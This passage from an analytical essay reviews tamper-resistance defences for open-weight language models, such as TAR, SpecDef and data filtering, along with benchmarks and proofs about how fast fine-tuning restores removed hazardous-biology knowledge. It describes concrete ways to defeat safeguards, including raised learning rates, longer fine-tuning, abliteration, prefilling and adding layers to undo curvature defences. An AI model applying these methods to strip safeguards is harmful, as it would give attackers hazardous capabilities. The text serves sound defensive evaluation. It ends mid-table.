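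Tamirisa's group exclude attackers who use a "significant fraction" of pretraining compute. If that means 1%, the limit for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, some 18,000 times the compute used in their attacks. TAR's tests provide no evidence about budgets between the two, though its stated threat includes them.

The FLOP or token count of a single attack also leaves out the choice of optimiser and the compute spent searching for an attack that works. PATCHER's overall rate of harmful answers was 4.0% when the attacker used the Muon optimiser and 44.9% with RMSProp. Changing the optimiser takes almost no extra compute once the attacker knows which one works, but finding that out can take many runs. Trying all 26 of TAR's biosecurity attacks once would take about 10^19 FLOP, nearly as much as the single *Deep Ignorance* attack.

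Attacks with the same number of steps can also use different amounts of distinct text. TAR's attacks draw 32,000 passages in 500 steps. One of its biology collections has only 7,558 passages, so the attacker goes through it about four times. The collection that TAR did not train on has 598,933, so the attacker uses about a twentieth of it and never repeats a passage. Someone who had to find or write the text would need about four times as much for the second attack. These counts don't measure how useful the text is.

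Training steps are a reasonable way to compare defences when everything else about the attack stays the same. An attacker with more chips can process more text per step but can't start a step until the previous one has finished, so steps also measure how much of the attack must run in sequence, which tokens don't. A developer who reports steps should also report the batch size, passage length, learning rate, optimiser, number of failed runs and source of the text.

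### Standard budgets in TamperBench and TamperTest

The papers also differ in how they score a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the evaluations of four well-known defences, including TAR, and found no safety test that all four used. Their framework runs nine attacks on each model. Some attacks fine-tune the model on harmful, harmless or multilingual data, and one changes the model's internal representations while it runs.

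For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result, for a total of 7,560 trials across 21 models. Henderson's group wanted attacks to require talent, and the search replaces some of that talent. The 40-trial limit caps attempts but not compute, so the same number of fine-tuning runs takes about 13 times as much compute on a model with 8 billion parameters as on one with 0.6 billion.

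A trial counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 40% would have to stay at 36% or above. This limit corresponds to the usefulness threshold u in the security game. MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair stand-in for other abilities, because when scores on it fell by 10% or more, scores for maths, coding, conversation and following instructions each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

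TamperBench reports the worst result over all the attacks and an average over the malicious ones. The worst result suits a security claim better, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. Hossain and colleagues treat the average as a rough guide to how much an attacker would have to search. Judged by the worst result, all 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, keep the attack fixed and look at what happens along the way. Each of four attacks runs for 500 steps, with 8 passages of 2,048 tokens per step. This comes to the same 8.2 million tokens as a default TAR attack, although the batch sizes look very different. Every 100 steps they measure safety, which is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability, which is its average score on three general tests. They combine the two in the tamper resistance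 integral:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to the last step

The published scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they are evidently averages per step. Suppose two models begin with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.6, and an attack eventually cuts the safety of both to 0.35. A test run only at the end would give both a score of 0.21. If the first model resists the attack until step 400 and the second fails by step 100, their integrals are about 0.43 and 0.23, so the model that lasted longer scores higher.

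However, TamperTest lowers a model's score when an attack destroys the model's capability, as if the defender had lost, while TamperBench counts such an attack as a failure. TAR averaged a safety of 0.917 in these tests. Guessing on four-option questions gives 75% wrong answers, so a safety above 0.75 suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers. TAR's capability fell to 0.144, and it finished last of the eleven models.

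TamperTest's approach would make sense if the damage also affected honest users. Tamirisa's group tested this by fine-tuning their biosecurity model on economics texts. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the forbidden questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warn that a user whose data happened to include forbidden material could still damage the model. TamperBench's rule is better for a security claim, and a developer could report the effect on honest users separately.

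Small differences in the integral probably mean little. Each test uses only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Halving the number of passages per step lowered one model's result by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. That difference of 0.005 is less than a quarter of the change from halving the passages.

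## Why surviving a set of attacks does not bound all attackers

Let S be the smallest budget with which anyone could restore the capability. If an attack succeeds at a cost of 10^18 FLOP, S is at most 10^18. If an attack fails at 10^18 FLOP, only that attack has failed at that price, and someone else may know a method that costs 10^14. So a set of tests can only give an upper bound on S:

S ≤ cost of the cheapest attack that succeeded

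The developer wants to claim that S is greater than some budget c. This is a lower bound, so it covers every attack within that budget, including untried ones. Running more attacks can reduce the upper bound on S but never produces a lower bound. If every attack in the suite fails, the only upper bound left is the smallest budget needed to get such a model without the release, for example by retraining from scratch. S could then be anywhere from almost zero to that budget.

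Tamirisa and colleagues limit their conclusion about TAR to the attacks they tested. They call TAR the first method that is robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". To extend that claim to all attackers, a reader has to assume that the tested attacks are representative.

### Attacks are not a random sample

Sampling often justifies claims about things nobody has tested. If a factory tests 59 light bulbs picked at random and all of them work, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its bulbs are faulty, because at a 5% fault rate all 59 would work less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). This works because the factory picked the bulbs at random and its customers get bulbs from the same batch.

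Researchers can't pick attacks at random, because no one knows the full set of possible attacks or what share of them would succeed. They test the attacks they can think of, often ones that have public code and run on the chips they have. Real attackers don't choose at random either, since they look for whatever works.

Even if attacks were a random sample, surviving them would give the developer little assurance. If a developer tried 26 randomly drawn attacks, as many as Tamirisa's group ran on the biosecurity version of TAR, and all of them failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 11% of attacks succeed, since 0.89^26 is about 0.05. But if the true rate were 11%, an attacker who drew 26 new attacks would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To limit that attacker's chance to 5% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 1,500 failed attacks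 in a row.

The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The developer commits to one defence and publishes it, and the attacker can then study the weights and any paper about the method before choosing an attack. Even if some defence exists for each attack, the developer needs a single defence that stops them all.

### Running the same attacks again

The clearest evidence comes from outside researchers re-testing published defences. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) examined TAR and representation noising, mostly using the kinds of attack that each defence claimed to resist.

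A re-evaluation of representation noising used the original group's model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which it shuffled. It ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the ordinary Llama 2 model after the same attack. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original group had reported its runs accurately. But an attacker can run the attack five times with little compute and keep the most harmful result.

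They repeated three of TAR's original attacks five times each and found the same problem. The results also changed when they used a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly adjusted the fine-tuning settings, or altered the prompt format in the final capability test. Changing the prompt format doesn't affect the attack, so if a model fails in one format and passes in another, the failed test missed knowledge the model already had.

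Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make tampering harder for some attackers. They chose these two defences partly because both papers stated clearly what would count as a failure.

### Changing the learning rate

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned defended models to restore their knowledge of hazardous biology, using several learning rates. They counted the steps each model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, averaged over three runs, and stopped at 510 steps. Four of their rows show how much the learning rate mattered:

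| Model | Rate 10^-6 | Rate 5 × 10^-6 | Rate 10^-5 | Rate 3 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Representation noising | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strict filter | Not run | Not run | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

TAR looks secure at the lowest learning rate, where it had barely moved from its initial 29.0% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% in about 66 steps. Someone who tested only the lowest rate would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps at that rate, which shows that the rate was high enough for learning. This experiment puts an upper bound of 66 steps on TAR's security, and the 510-step result doesn't change that bound.

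The table shows two of the nine defences of this kind that the group tested. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine kept the model below 60% for the full 510 steps. At 10^-5, all nine failed after an average of 70 steps or fewer. TAR still did better than most at that rate, taking about three times as many steps to attack as the undefended model.

The row for *Deep Ignorance* is surprising, because the paper reported resistance for up to 10,000 steps. The difference may partly come from the test questions. *Deep Ignorance* removed the WMDP questions that are easy to guess, whereas this test used the full set, on which the filtered model scored 40.8% before the attack. Reaching 60% on the full set could therefore require less restored knowledge. The filtered model still resisted the attack for all 510 steps at a learning rate of 10^-5, at which every defence added after training had failed.

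### Continuing the same attack

An attacker can also run an attack for longer than the researchers did. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and finds that each assumes a limited attacker. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights or activations, and some train it against a short simulated attack. Others remove harmful information from the activations as they are at release, or train the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its other abilities. Nothing enforces these assumptions after release, so a long enough attack should move the model beyond the conditions the defence was built for.

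To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, in 3,375 steps of eight examples. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and general ability on 600 questions. They deliberately didn't adapt the attack to any of the defences.

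Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. On Llama 2, a defence called Vaccine held harmfulness at 0.013 before the attack, but it reached 0.393 by the end. General ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so training for longer did not hurt the attacker.

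The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker than it sounds because it counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. Some of the attacks also damaged the model. Against the CTRAP defence on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a drop of about 13%. A referee that limits this drop to 10%, as TamperBench does, might not count the attack as a win.

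A defence called VAA held out on Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the attack at all three learning rates. However, the defended model's general ability was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so it might have failed the usefulness test before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues note that their attack made only three passes through the data, so they can't say whether VAA would survive a longer one. They also ran each combination only once, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found about the order of the examples.

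Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have a simple check for this problem. In a 2019 guide that Zloczower and colleagues cite, Carlini and others recommend plotting an attack's success against its number of steps and confirming that doubling the steps doesn't make the attack more successful. They note that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Attacks that skip training

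A longer attack is still fine-tuning, which these defences were built to resist. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two training-free attacks on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a "self-destructive" defence that makes harmful training damage the model's general abilities. Abliteration is a small weight edit that stops a model refusing. Prefilling makes the model continue from a compliant opening instead of starting its own reply.

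Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests before any attack. After abliteration, it gave them to between 73% and 96%, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary safety-trained model reached 85% to 97%, so SEAM added little protection. TAR did better, at 26% to 62%. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect at this size, mostly adding less than ten percentage points.

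These success rates favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit, varying the layer and strength, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 modified models answered it. A version picked at random succeeded against SEAM only 4% or 5% of the time. But when they first compared versions on separate requests and kept the best ten, those ten reached 70% to 96%, almost as high as all 96. This search takes little compute because testing a version only requires running the model.

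The TAR numbers are less reliable. On the HarmBench requests, TAR gave harmful answers 29% of the time with no attack, although the paper's abstract gives rates below 10% before the attacks. The paper also reports two different results for the full set of edits on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another. The SEAM results agree across tables, so they are better evidence that a defence can resist fine-tuning but fail against a method that needs less compute.

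*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found large increases in harmful answers on three other models, which supports the same conclusion. But both studies concern refusals. Removing a refusal can reveal knowledge the model still has, but it can't supply knowledge the developer kept out of the training data.

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the safety training, which reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. This is sensible engineering, but it repeats the loop of attack and repair that Bellare and Rogaway criticised. The repaired defence has survived one more kind of attack, but an attacker can still choose another.

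### What larger suites add

A larger attack suite finds more failures, so it usually gives a tighter upper bound on tamper resistance. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under the worst of nine attacks while keeping most of its general ability. For 14 of the models, the most damaging attack was "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak prompt. Without that attack in the suite, many of the models would have looked somewhat safer than they are.

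TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama 3 model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge exam, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of this loss to TAR not answering in the requested format, and the rest to wrong answers.

They also showed how much a result depends on the attack. They weakened one fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every defence they had tuned this way. A paper that reported only the weak attack could truthfully describe Booster as highly effective.

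Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred steps. But at 64 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only about 156 steps, so some of the papers' claims may agree with the outside tests. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they restate the comparison, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

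Qi and colleagues report that TAR's makers at first claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues broke it in about 66. The ratio of about 75 is rough because the two groups used different versions of Llama and may have used different attack text. Both figures are in steps, though, so a difference in units can't explain the gap.

Closing the gap by testing every attack would be expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, training algorithm and data, and that researchers don't yet know which combinations are redundant. They also found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The developers of most of these models have therefore not published even an upper bound on tamper resistance.

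### The same mistake with image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have faced this problem before with adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, though a person would hardly notice the change. The standard method of making them uses the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many defences that made such attacks fail.

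In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences of this kind that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. Their paper appeared at another conference only three months after ICLR. Many of the defences still had the original weakness and had only made the gradient useless, so attacks that followed it failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this can happen. A defence can include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness that makes the gradient noisy, or pass the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

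TAR's results may be a similar case. The attack made almost no progress at a learning rate of 10^-6, which could look as if the capability were gone, but a higher learning rate recovered it quickly. Tamirisa's group saw something like this during development, when an early version of their method raised the attacker's loss only for the first few steps.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, later became the standard test. They helped, but a defence that survived them could still be broken. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Designers have little incentive to break their own work, and they tend to imagine the attacks they have already prepared for.

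*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports the same failure in language models. They studied twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. By tuning general search methods to each defence, and in some cases using human testers, the group got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. These attackers could change only the model's input, whereas someone with open weights can also change the model itself.

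### Nobody has proved AES secure either

The best objection to this argument is that nobody has proved a lower bound on the work needed to break AES. Bellare and Rogaway's figure is a conjecture, and nobody can rule out a fast attack that hasn't been found. Banks rely on AES mostly because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. A developer might ask why the same kind of evidence isn't enough for a safeguard.

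The objection is logically correct. The best known attack on AES also gives only an upper bound on the work needed to break it, and no number of failed attacks can establish a lower bound. So a safeguard can't be rejected just because the evidence for it consists of failed attacks. It should be judged on how good that evidence is, and cryptographers have three replies on that point.

Surviving attacks is stronger evidence in cryptography partly because cryptographers all attack the same problem. The US standards agency chose AES in 2000 after a public competition with fifteen candidates, and the cipher hasn't changed since. Anyone who broke it would become famous, and a failed attempt from 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use today. Safeguards for open-weight models don't accumulate evidence in this way. Twelve of the fifteen defences in the survey by Zloczower and colleagues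 have appeared since 2025, usually with no more than a few outside tests each. A developer who applies one of them to a new model creates a new target, so earlier failures to break it on another model count for less.

This reply has limits, because long scrutiny has sometimes missed a fatal flaw. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that the same agency was considering as a standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had been studying the underlying problem for about a decade. But AES has been studied for more than twice as long and has received far more attention. The comparison with AES also assumes that attacks on safeguards have failed, but most of the outside tests described above succeeded, often within a few hundred steps, so current safeguards have more in common with broken ciphers than with AES.

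The second reply is that reductions let analysts spend most of their time on a few components instead of checking every system from scratch. Thousands of systems use AES, and for many of them a reduction proves that anyone who breaks the system could also break AES. Safeguards have no comparable reductions, so confidence in one doesn't carry over to another.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argue that reductions deserve less trust than they get. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they object that calling such results "proofs of security" is misleading, because the proof depends on an unproved assumption and a particular model of what attackers can do. They prefer the term "reductionist security argument". They also discuss OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Many people believed it had been proved secure against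 a strong kind of attacker, until Victor Shoup found a gap in the argument seven years later. In a sequel, Koblitz and Menezes examine reductions so loose that they guarantee nothing at the key lengths people use.

These criticisms weaken the second reply, but they don't help a developer whose safeguard has no reduction. Shoup could find the gap because the claim and the argument were precise enough to check, and other researchers then proved a version for RSA. Even without Koblitz and Menezes's criticisms, the second reply is limited. AES has no reduction to a simpler problem, so the reply supports systems built on AES but not the cipher itself. The case for the cipher has to come from the scrutiny it has received and from its security margin.

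The third reply, and probably the strongest, concerns the margin. In 2011, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on AES-128 that takes about 2^126 computations, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. It remains close to the best known single-key attack that uses no precomputed tables. A decade of public work on the standard had therefore saved attackers about two bits, or a factor of about four. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, raising the learning rate, which required no new idea, cut the attack on TAR from more than 510 steps to 66. That is a factor of at least 7.7, or about three bits.

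With a wide margin, the conjecture can be quite wrong without anyone being harmed. If someone found an attack on AES a billion times faster than trying every key, it would still take about 2^98 computations, or about 10,000 years on the million fast machines imagined earlier, which together test 10^18 keys a second. A safeguard can't have that much room for error, because an attacker could instead retrain the model, and retraining the small Llama 3 model takes only about 2^23 times as much compute as a 500-step attack. A billionfold (about 2^30) improvement in attacks would wipe out the margin of even a perfect safeguard. The margins researchers have measured are much smaller still. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a safeguard that lasted ten times longer than today's might add only a few hundred dollars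 to the attacker's costs.

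## What has been proved about how long recovery takes

Failed attacks can't establish the minimum budget a successful attack needs, so a developer who wants a lower bound needs a proof. Most proofs published so far concern hitting time, the number of training updates an attack needs to reach a chosen loss. Many rely on an old result in optimisation that gradient descent must take smaller steps when the loss curves more sharply.

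### Curvature and the learning rate

Suppose the loss depends on one weight, x, and equals 500x². Its gradient is 1000x, so at a learning rate of η each update multiplies x by 1 − 1000η. At η = 0.001 that factor is 0, and x reaches the minimum in one update. At η = 0.0021 the factor is −1.1, so each update overshoots the minimum and leaves x 10% further from it. After 50 updates x is about 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started. In general, if the curvature is L, training diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/L, and 1/L is the largest rate that doesn't overshoot.

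One sharp direction can slow training for the whole model, because attackers usually apply the same learning rate to every weight. In the earlier example, with a loss of ½(1000x² + y²), the x direction limits the learning rate to about 0.001. At that rate y shrinks by a thousandth per update, so the attack took about 1,150 updates. If a defender could raise the 1000 to a million, the rate would have to fall to about 10^-6 and the attack would take about 1.15 million updates.

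Learning rates also have a practical minimum. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below 10^-6 with ordinary optimisers. A developer who makes the curvature of the loss high enough might therefore leave the attacker with no usable learning rate.

### Which way the iteration bounds point

The paper states this with two formulas for the number of updates, k. In both, D is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker is looking for.

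Gradient descent: k ≥ (L × D)² / ε², to bring the size of the gradient down to ε

Nesterov's method: k ≥ √(2L × D² / ε) − 1, to bring the loss within ε of its minimum

Nesterov's method is a version of gradient descent that builds up momentum. Both formulas grow with L. The paper calls them lower bounds, but its proofs take a limit on how large the error can be after k updates and find a k that makes this limit equal to ε. This shows that k updates are enough, but not that fewer would fail.

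In the one-weight example, with a loss of 500x², starting at x = 1 and with ε = 1, the first formula gives a million updates, but gradient descent at a rate of 0.001 needs only one.

A guarantee for one method also leaves the attacker free to use another. On the two-weight example, Nesterov's formula promises a loss of 0.05 within 282 updates, against about 1,150 for gradient descent at a constant rate. An attacker who knows both curvatures can do it in two. The first update uses a rate of 0.001, which moves x to 0, and the second uses a rate of 1, which moves y to 0. (Rounding errors would make this fragile in a large model, since a rate of 1 multiplies any leftover error in x by 999.)

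Rosati and colleagues also mention a true lower bound: no method using only gradients can have a better rate than Nesterov's. The standard proof constructs a loss that links many weights in a chain, so that each gradient reveals information about only one more weight. No such method can therefore be guaranteed to be faster on every loss with curvature L. The theorem gives no bound for any particular loss, such as a published model's loss on a collection of biology papers.

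*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* raises the same objection to an earlier guarantee based on curvature, then proves upper and lower bounds for plain gradient descent, assuming the loss curves upwards everywhere. One update can lower the loss by at most the learning rate times the squared size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of size 0.1, each update lowers the loss by at most 0.00001, so lowering it by 1 would take at least 100,000 updates if the gradient never grew.

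This is a lower bound of the kind a certificate needs, but it depends on the gradient at every point the attack passes through, and the developer directly controls only the gradient at the starting point. It also covers only plain gradient descent. The common optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so small gradients don't force small steps. And the loss of a real language model doesn't curve upwards everywhere.

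### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, that raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. In a toy version, the model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. With a = b = 1, the output is x. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the output is still x, but for an input of 1 the curvature in the direction of b, which is a², has risen from 1 to a million. Training then diverges at any learning rate above about 0.000002.

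In a real model the weights form matrices, and a matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α and inserts an extra layer after each one to undo the increase. The paper proves that the curvature of the loss is at least a certain multiple of the altered singular value. That multiple depends on the neighbouring layers and how they line up, so the developer has to find a large enough α by testing. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss takes under 15 seconds. The Llama model's scores on standard exams changed by at most about one percentage point, even when α was a billion.

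The main test used Llama 3.1 8B after an unlearning method called ELM had removed its knowledge of hazardous biology. SpecDef altered the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. With α at 10,000, every attack diverged at all five learning rates, and the model scored about 20% on the WMDP biology questions, no better than before the attack. Without SpecDef, the same model passed 60% in 20 to 120 steps. Three optimisers that use curvature also failed to get around the defence once α was large enough.

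An α that is too small can help the attacker. With the Muon optimiser at the highest learning rate tested, setting α to 1,000 cut the average attack from 316 steps to 140, though the three runs varied widely. Larger curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up training if it doesn't diverge.

SpecDef doesn't claim to be secure. An attacker who notices the extra layers can multiply each one by its neighbour to get back the original matrix, just as anyone could multiply 1,000 by 0.001 in the toy model. This takes one matrix multiplication per protected layer and makes the model smaller. SpecDef also blocks training on every subject, including honest uses such as a hospital adapting the model to its own paperwork.

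The paper suggests fixing the second problem by tying the curvature to particular kinds of text. A later paper from the group, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026), addresses this, as its title indicates. A finite-sample guarantee holds when the developer has only a limited number of examples. Rosati and colleagues, writing about information removal, group it with the SpecDef paper as work on curvature changes that preserve a model's function, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". So a guarantee of this type should be read as applying only to the attacks it assumes. Tying the guarantee to a distribution adds another condition, since the attacker chooses the training text and can pick text the developer didn't anticipate.

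### Undoing it with extra layers

Rosati and colleagues prove that hiding the large singular values, so that nobody could simply multiply the layers back together, wouldn't help a developer much. They first argue that, under standard assumptions about the inputs and the non-linear parts of a network, altering the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. They then prove that if M is the largest singular value in any of the network's n matrices, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers.

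Suppose M is a million and k is 4:

M^(1/4) = (10^6)^(1/4) = 10^1.5 ≈ 32

The attacker replaces a matrix that stretches some inputs a millionfold with four matrices that each stretch them about 32 times. Applied one after another, the four matrices give the same output as the original. This adds three layers for every original one.

The theorem concerns singular values, so the group tested separately whether lowering them made the model trainable again. On the Llama model, with one protected layer and a learning rate of 3 × 10^-5, they got these results:

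| α | Layers added | Multiplier left in each layer | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0 | 100,000 | Diverged |
| 10^5 | 1 | 316 | 62% after 130 steps |
| 10^6 | 1 | 1,000 | Diverged |
| 10^6 | 2 | 100 | 60% after 100 steps |
| 10^9 | 2 | 1,000 | Diverged |
| 10^9 | 3 | 178 | 61% after 30 steps |

The attack worked whenever the remaining multiplier was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. If s is the largest multiplier that training tolerates, the attacker needs about k = log α / log s layers. Raising α a thousandfold, from 10^6 to 10^9, required one more layer.

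Protecting every layer forces the attacker to use more memory and computation. In a test on SmolLM2, SpecDef's extra layers enlarged the model from 360 million parameters to 876 million. To restore fast training, the attacker had to make this enlarged model about 4 times larger when α was 10^5, 6 times when it was 10^6 and 10 times when it was 10^7. In one case the attacker's model had 4.99 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the original SmolLM2. It needed 9.30 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.63, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

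These figures rise faster than the single-layer results would suggest. If they grew with the logarithm of α, they would go from 4 to 4.8 to 5.6. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderately large values in many layers multiply together, so the attacker has to split each layer more finely. Three measurements on one small model are too few to show how the figures grow at larger α.

Even on these figures, making α a hundred times larger multiplied the attacker's work by only 2.5, whereas adding seven bits to a cipher key would have multiplied it by 128. The developer can raise α as far as the computer's number format allows, but the theorem still describes an attack whose work grows with the number of added layers. If compute rose in proportion to size, the twelve-minute attack described earlier would take two hours on a model 10 times larger. That may discourage a casual user, but it doesn't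 justify a claim about every attacker with, say, a thousand dollars.

The paper presents this as "*provably* ruling out convergence-rate control" as a route to security guarantees. The proof covers defences that raise the curvature without changing the model's answers. Two other ways to slow gradient descent are trapping it in a bad local minimum and starting it far from any weights that have the capability. Rosati and colleagues set these aside based on earlier research, without proving a theorem. They reject distance because pretrained models are usually already close to weights that do well on a new task. That may be less true of a model trained without any data from an entire field of science.

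### Removing the information

Data filtering suggests a different proof. If no harmful text went into training, the weights contain no information about that text, and it seems plausible that an attacker would need a long time to add that information.

Rosati and colleagues tested this idea with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. They considered the information that the weights carry about a set of harmful examples, and the information that the model's internal representation carries about the right answer. A developer might hope that reducing either to zero guarantees slow recovery.

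Their counterexample is small enough to work by hand. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is X itself. The model has one weight for this task, a, and outputs a × X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The attacker's loss on any example is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the loss is ½ and the gradient is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves a to exactly 1, and the loss to 0. The same release could come from filtered training, with a second weight that learns a useful task from safe data while a stays at 0. Both kinds of information are then zero, and recovery takes one update.

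So no lower bound on recovery time that depends only on the amount of information can exceed one update when that amount is zero. Real filtered models may still need more than one update. The toy model recovers quickly because its input already contains the answer and only the last connection is missing. A language model trained on ordinary chemistry and medicine might have many of the features it needs for a forbidden topic, but how many has to be measured.

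A model with no information can also be impossible to retrain by plain gradient descent. If the output is a × b × X, the releases (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both always output 0. One update at a learning rate of 1 takes the first release to (1, 1), which solves the task. The second release has zero gradients for both weights, so its weights never change and the hitting time is infinite. But an attacker who sets both weights to 0.1 and trains at a learning rate of 0.5 brings the loss below 0.00001 in eight updates.

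The order of training examples also affects recovery time. Suppose a model with a single weight is trained on one harmful example with a label of +1 or −1, and each later safe example halves the weight. If the harmful example comes last, the weight is 0.5 or −0.5. If ten safe examples follow it, the weight is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The label can be read from the weight's sign in both cases, so the information is the same. But at a learning rate of 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 12 updates if the harmful example came last and 19 if the safe examples followed it.

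### Rescaling the weights

The toy model with two weights also shows why a certificate can guarantee only the worst-case recovery time. The releases (0, 1) and (0, 0.01) both always output 0. At a learning rate of 1, the first update takes the product a × b from 0 to 1 when starting from (0, 1), but only to 0.0001 when starting from (0, 0.01). However, an attacker can turn the second release into the first by multiplying b by 100 and dividing a by 100.

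The same trick works on language models. Their attention layers, which set how much each word influences another, contain two sets of weights, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the queries by α and dividing the keys by α therefore leaves every answer unchanged, apart from rounding. But under plain gradient descent, the queries then learn α² times more slowly and the keys α² times faster, which is a factor of 64 each way when α = 8.

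Rosati and colleagues use this to show a limit on what some certificates can guarantee. A certificate based on a quantity that rescaling doesn't change, such as mutual information, must give the same number for every rescaled version of the model, so that number can't exceed the hitting time of the version that recovers fastest. Such a certificate could still be useful if every version were slow to recover, but someone would have to prove that.

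In the experiment mentioned earlier, a change of this kind with α = 32 cut BERT-Tiny's recovery from 280 steps to 25. Unlearning had already reduced the model's accuracy on the target task from 91.7% to about 53%, close to guessing. Any certificate based on information could guarantee at most 25 steps for either version. This was a single pair of runs, but one fast version is enough to establish that limit.

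They then rescaled the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models. They attacked the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one three times each, using 293 updates of plain stochastic gradient descent on WMDP biology questions per run. The table gives the average final accuracy and the median update at which training accuracy first reached 60%.

| Model | α | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% in training |
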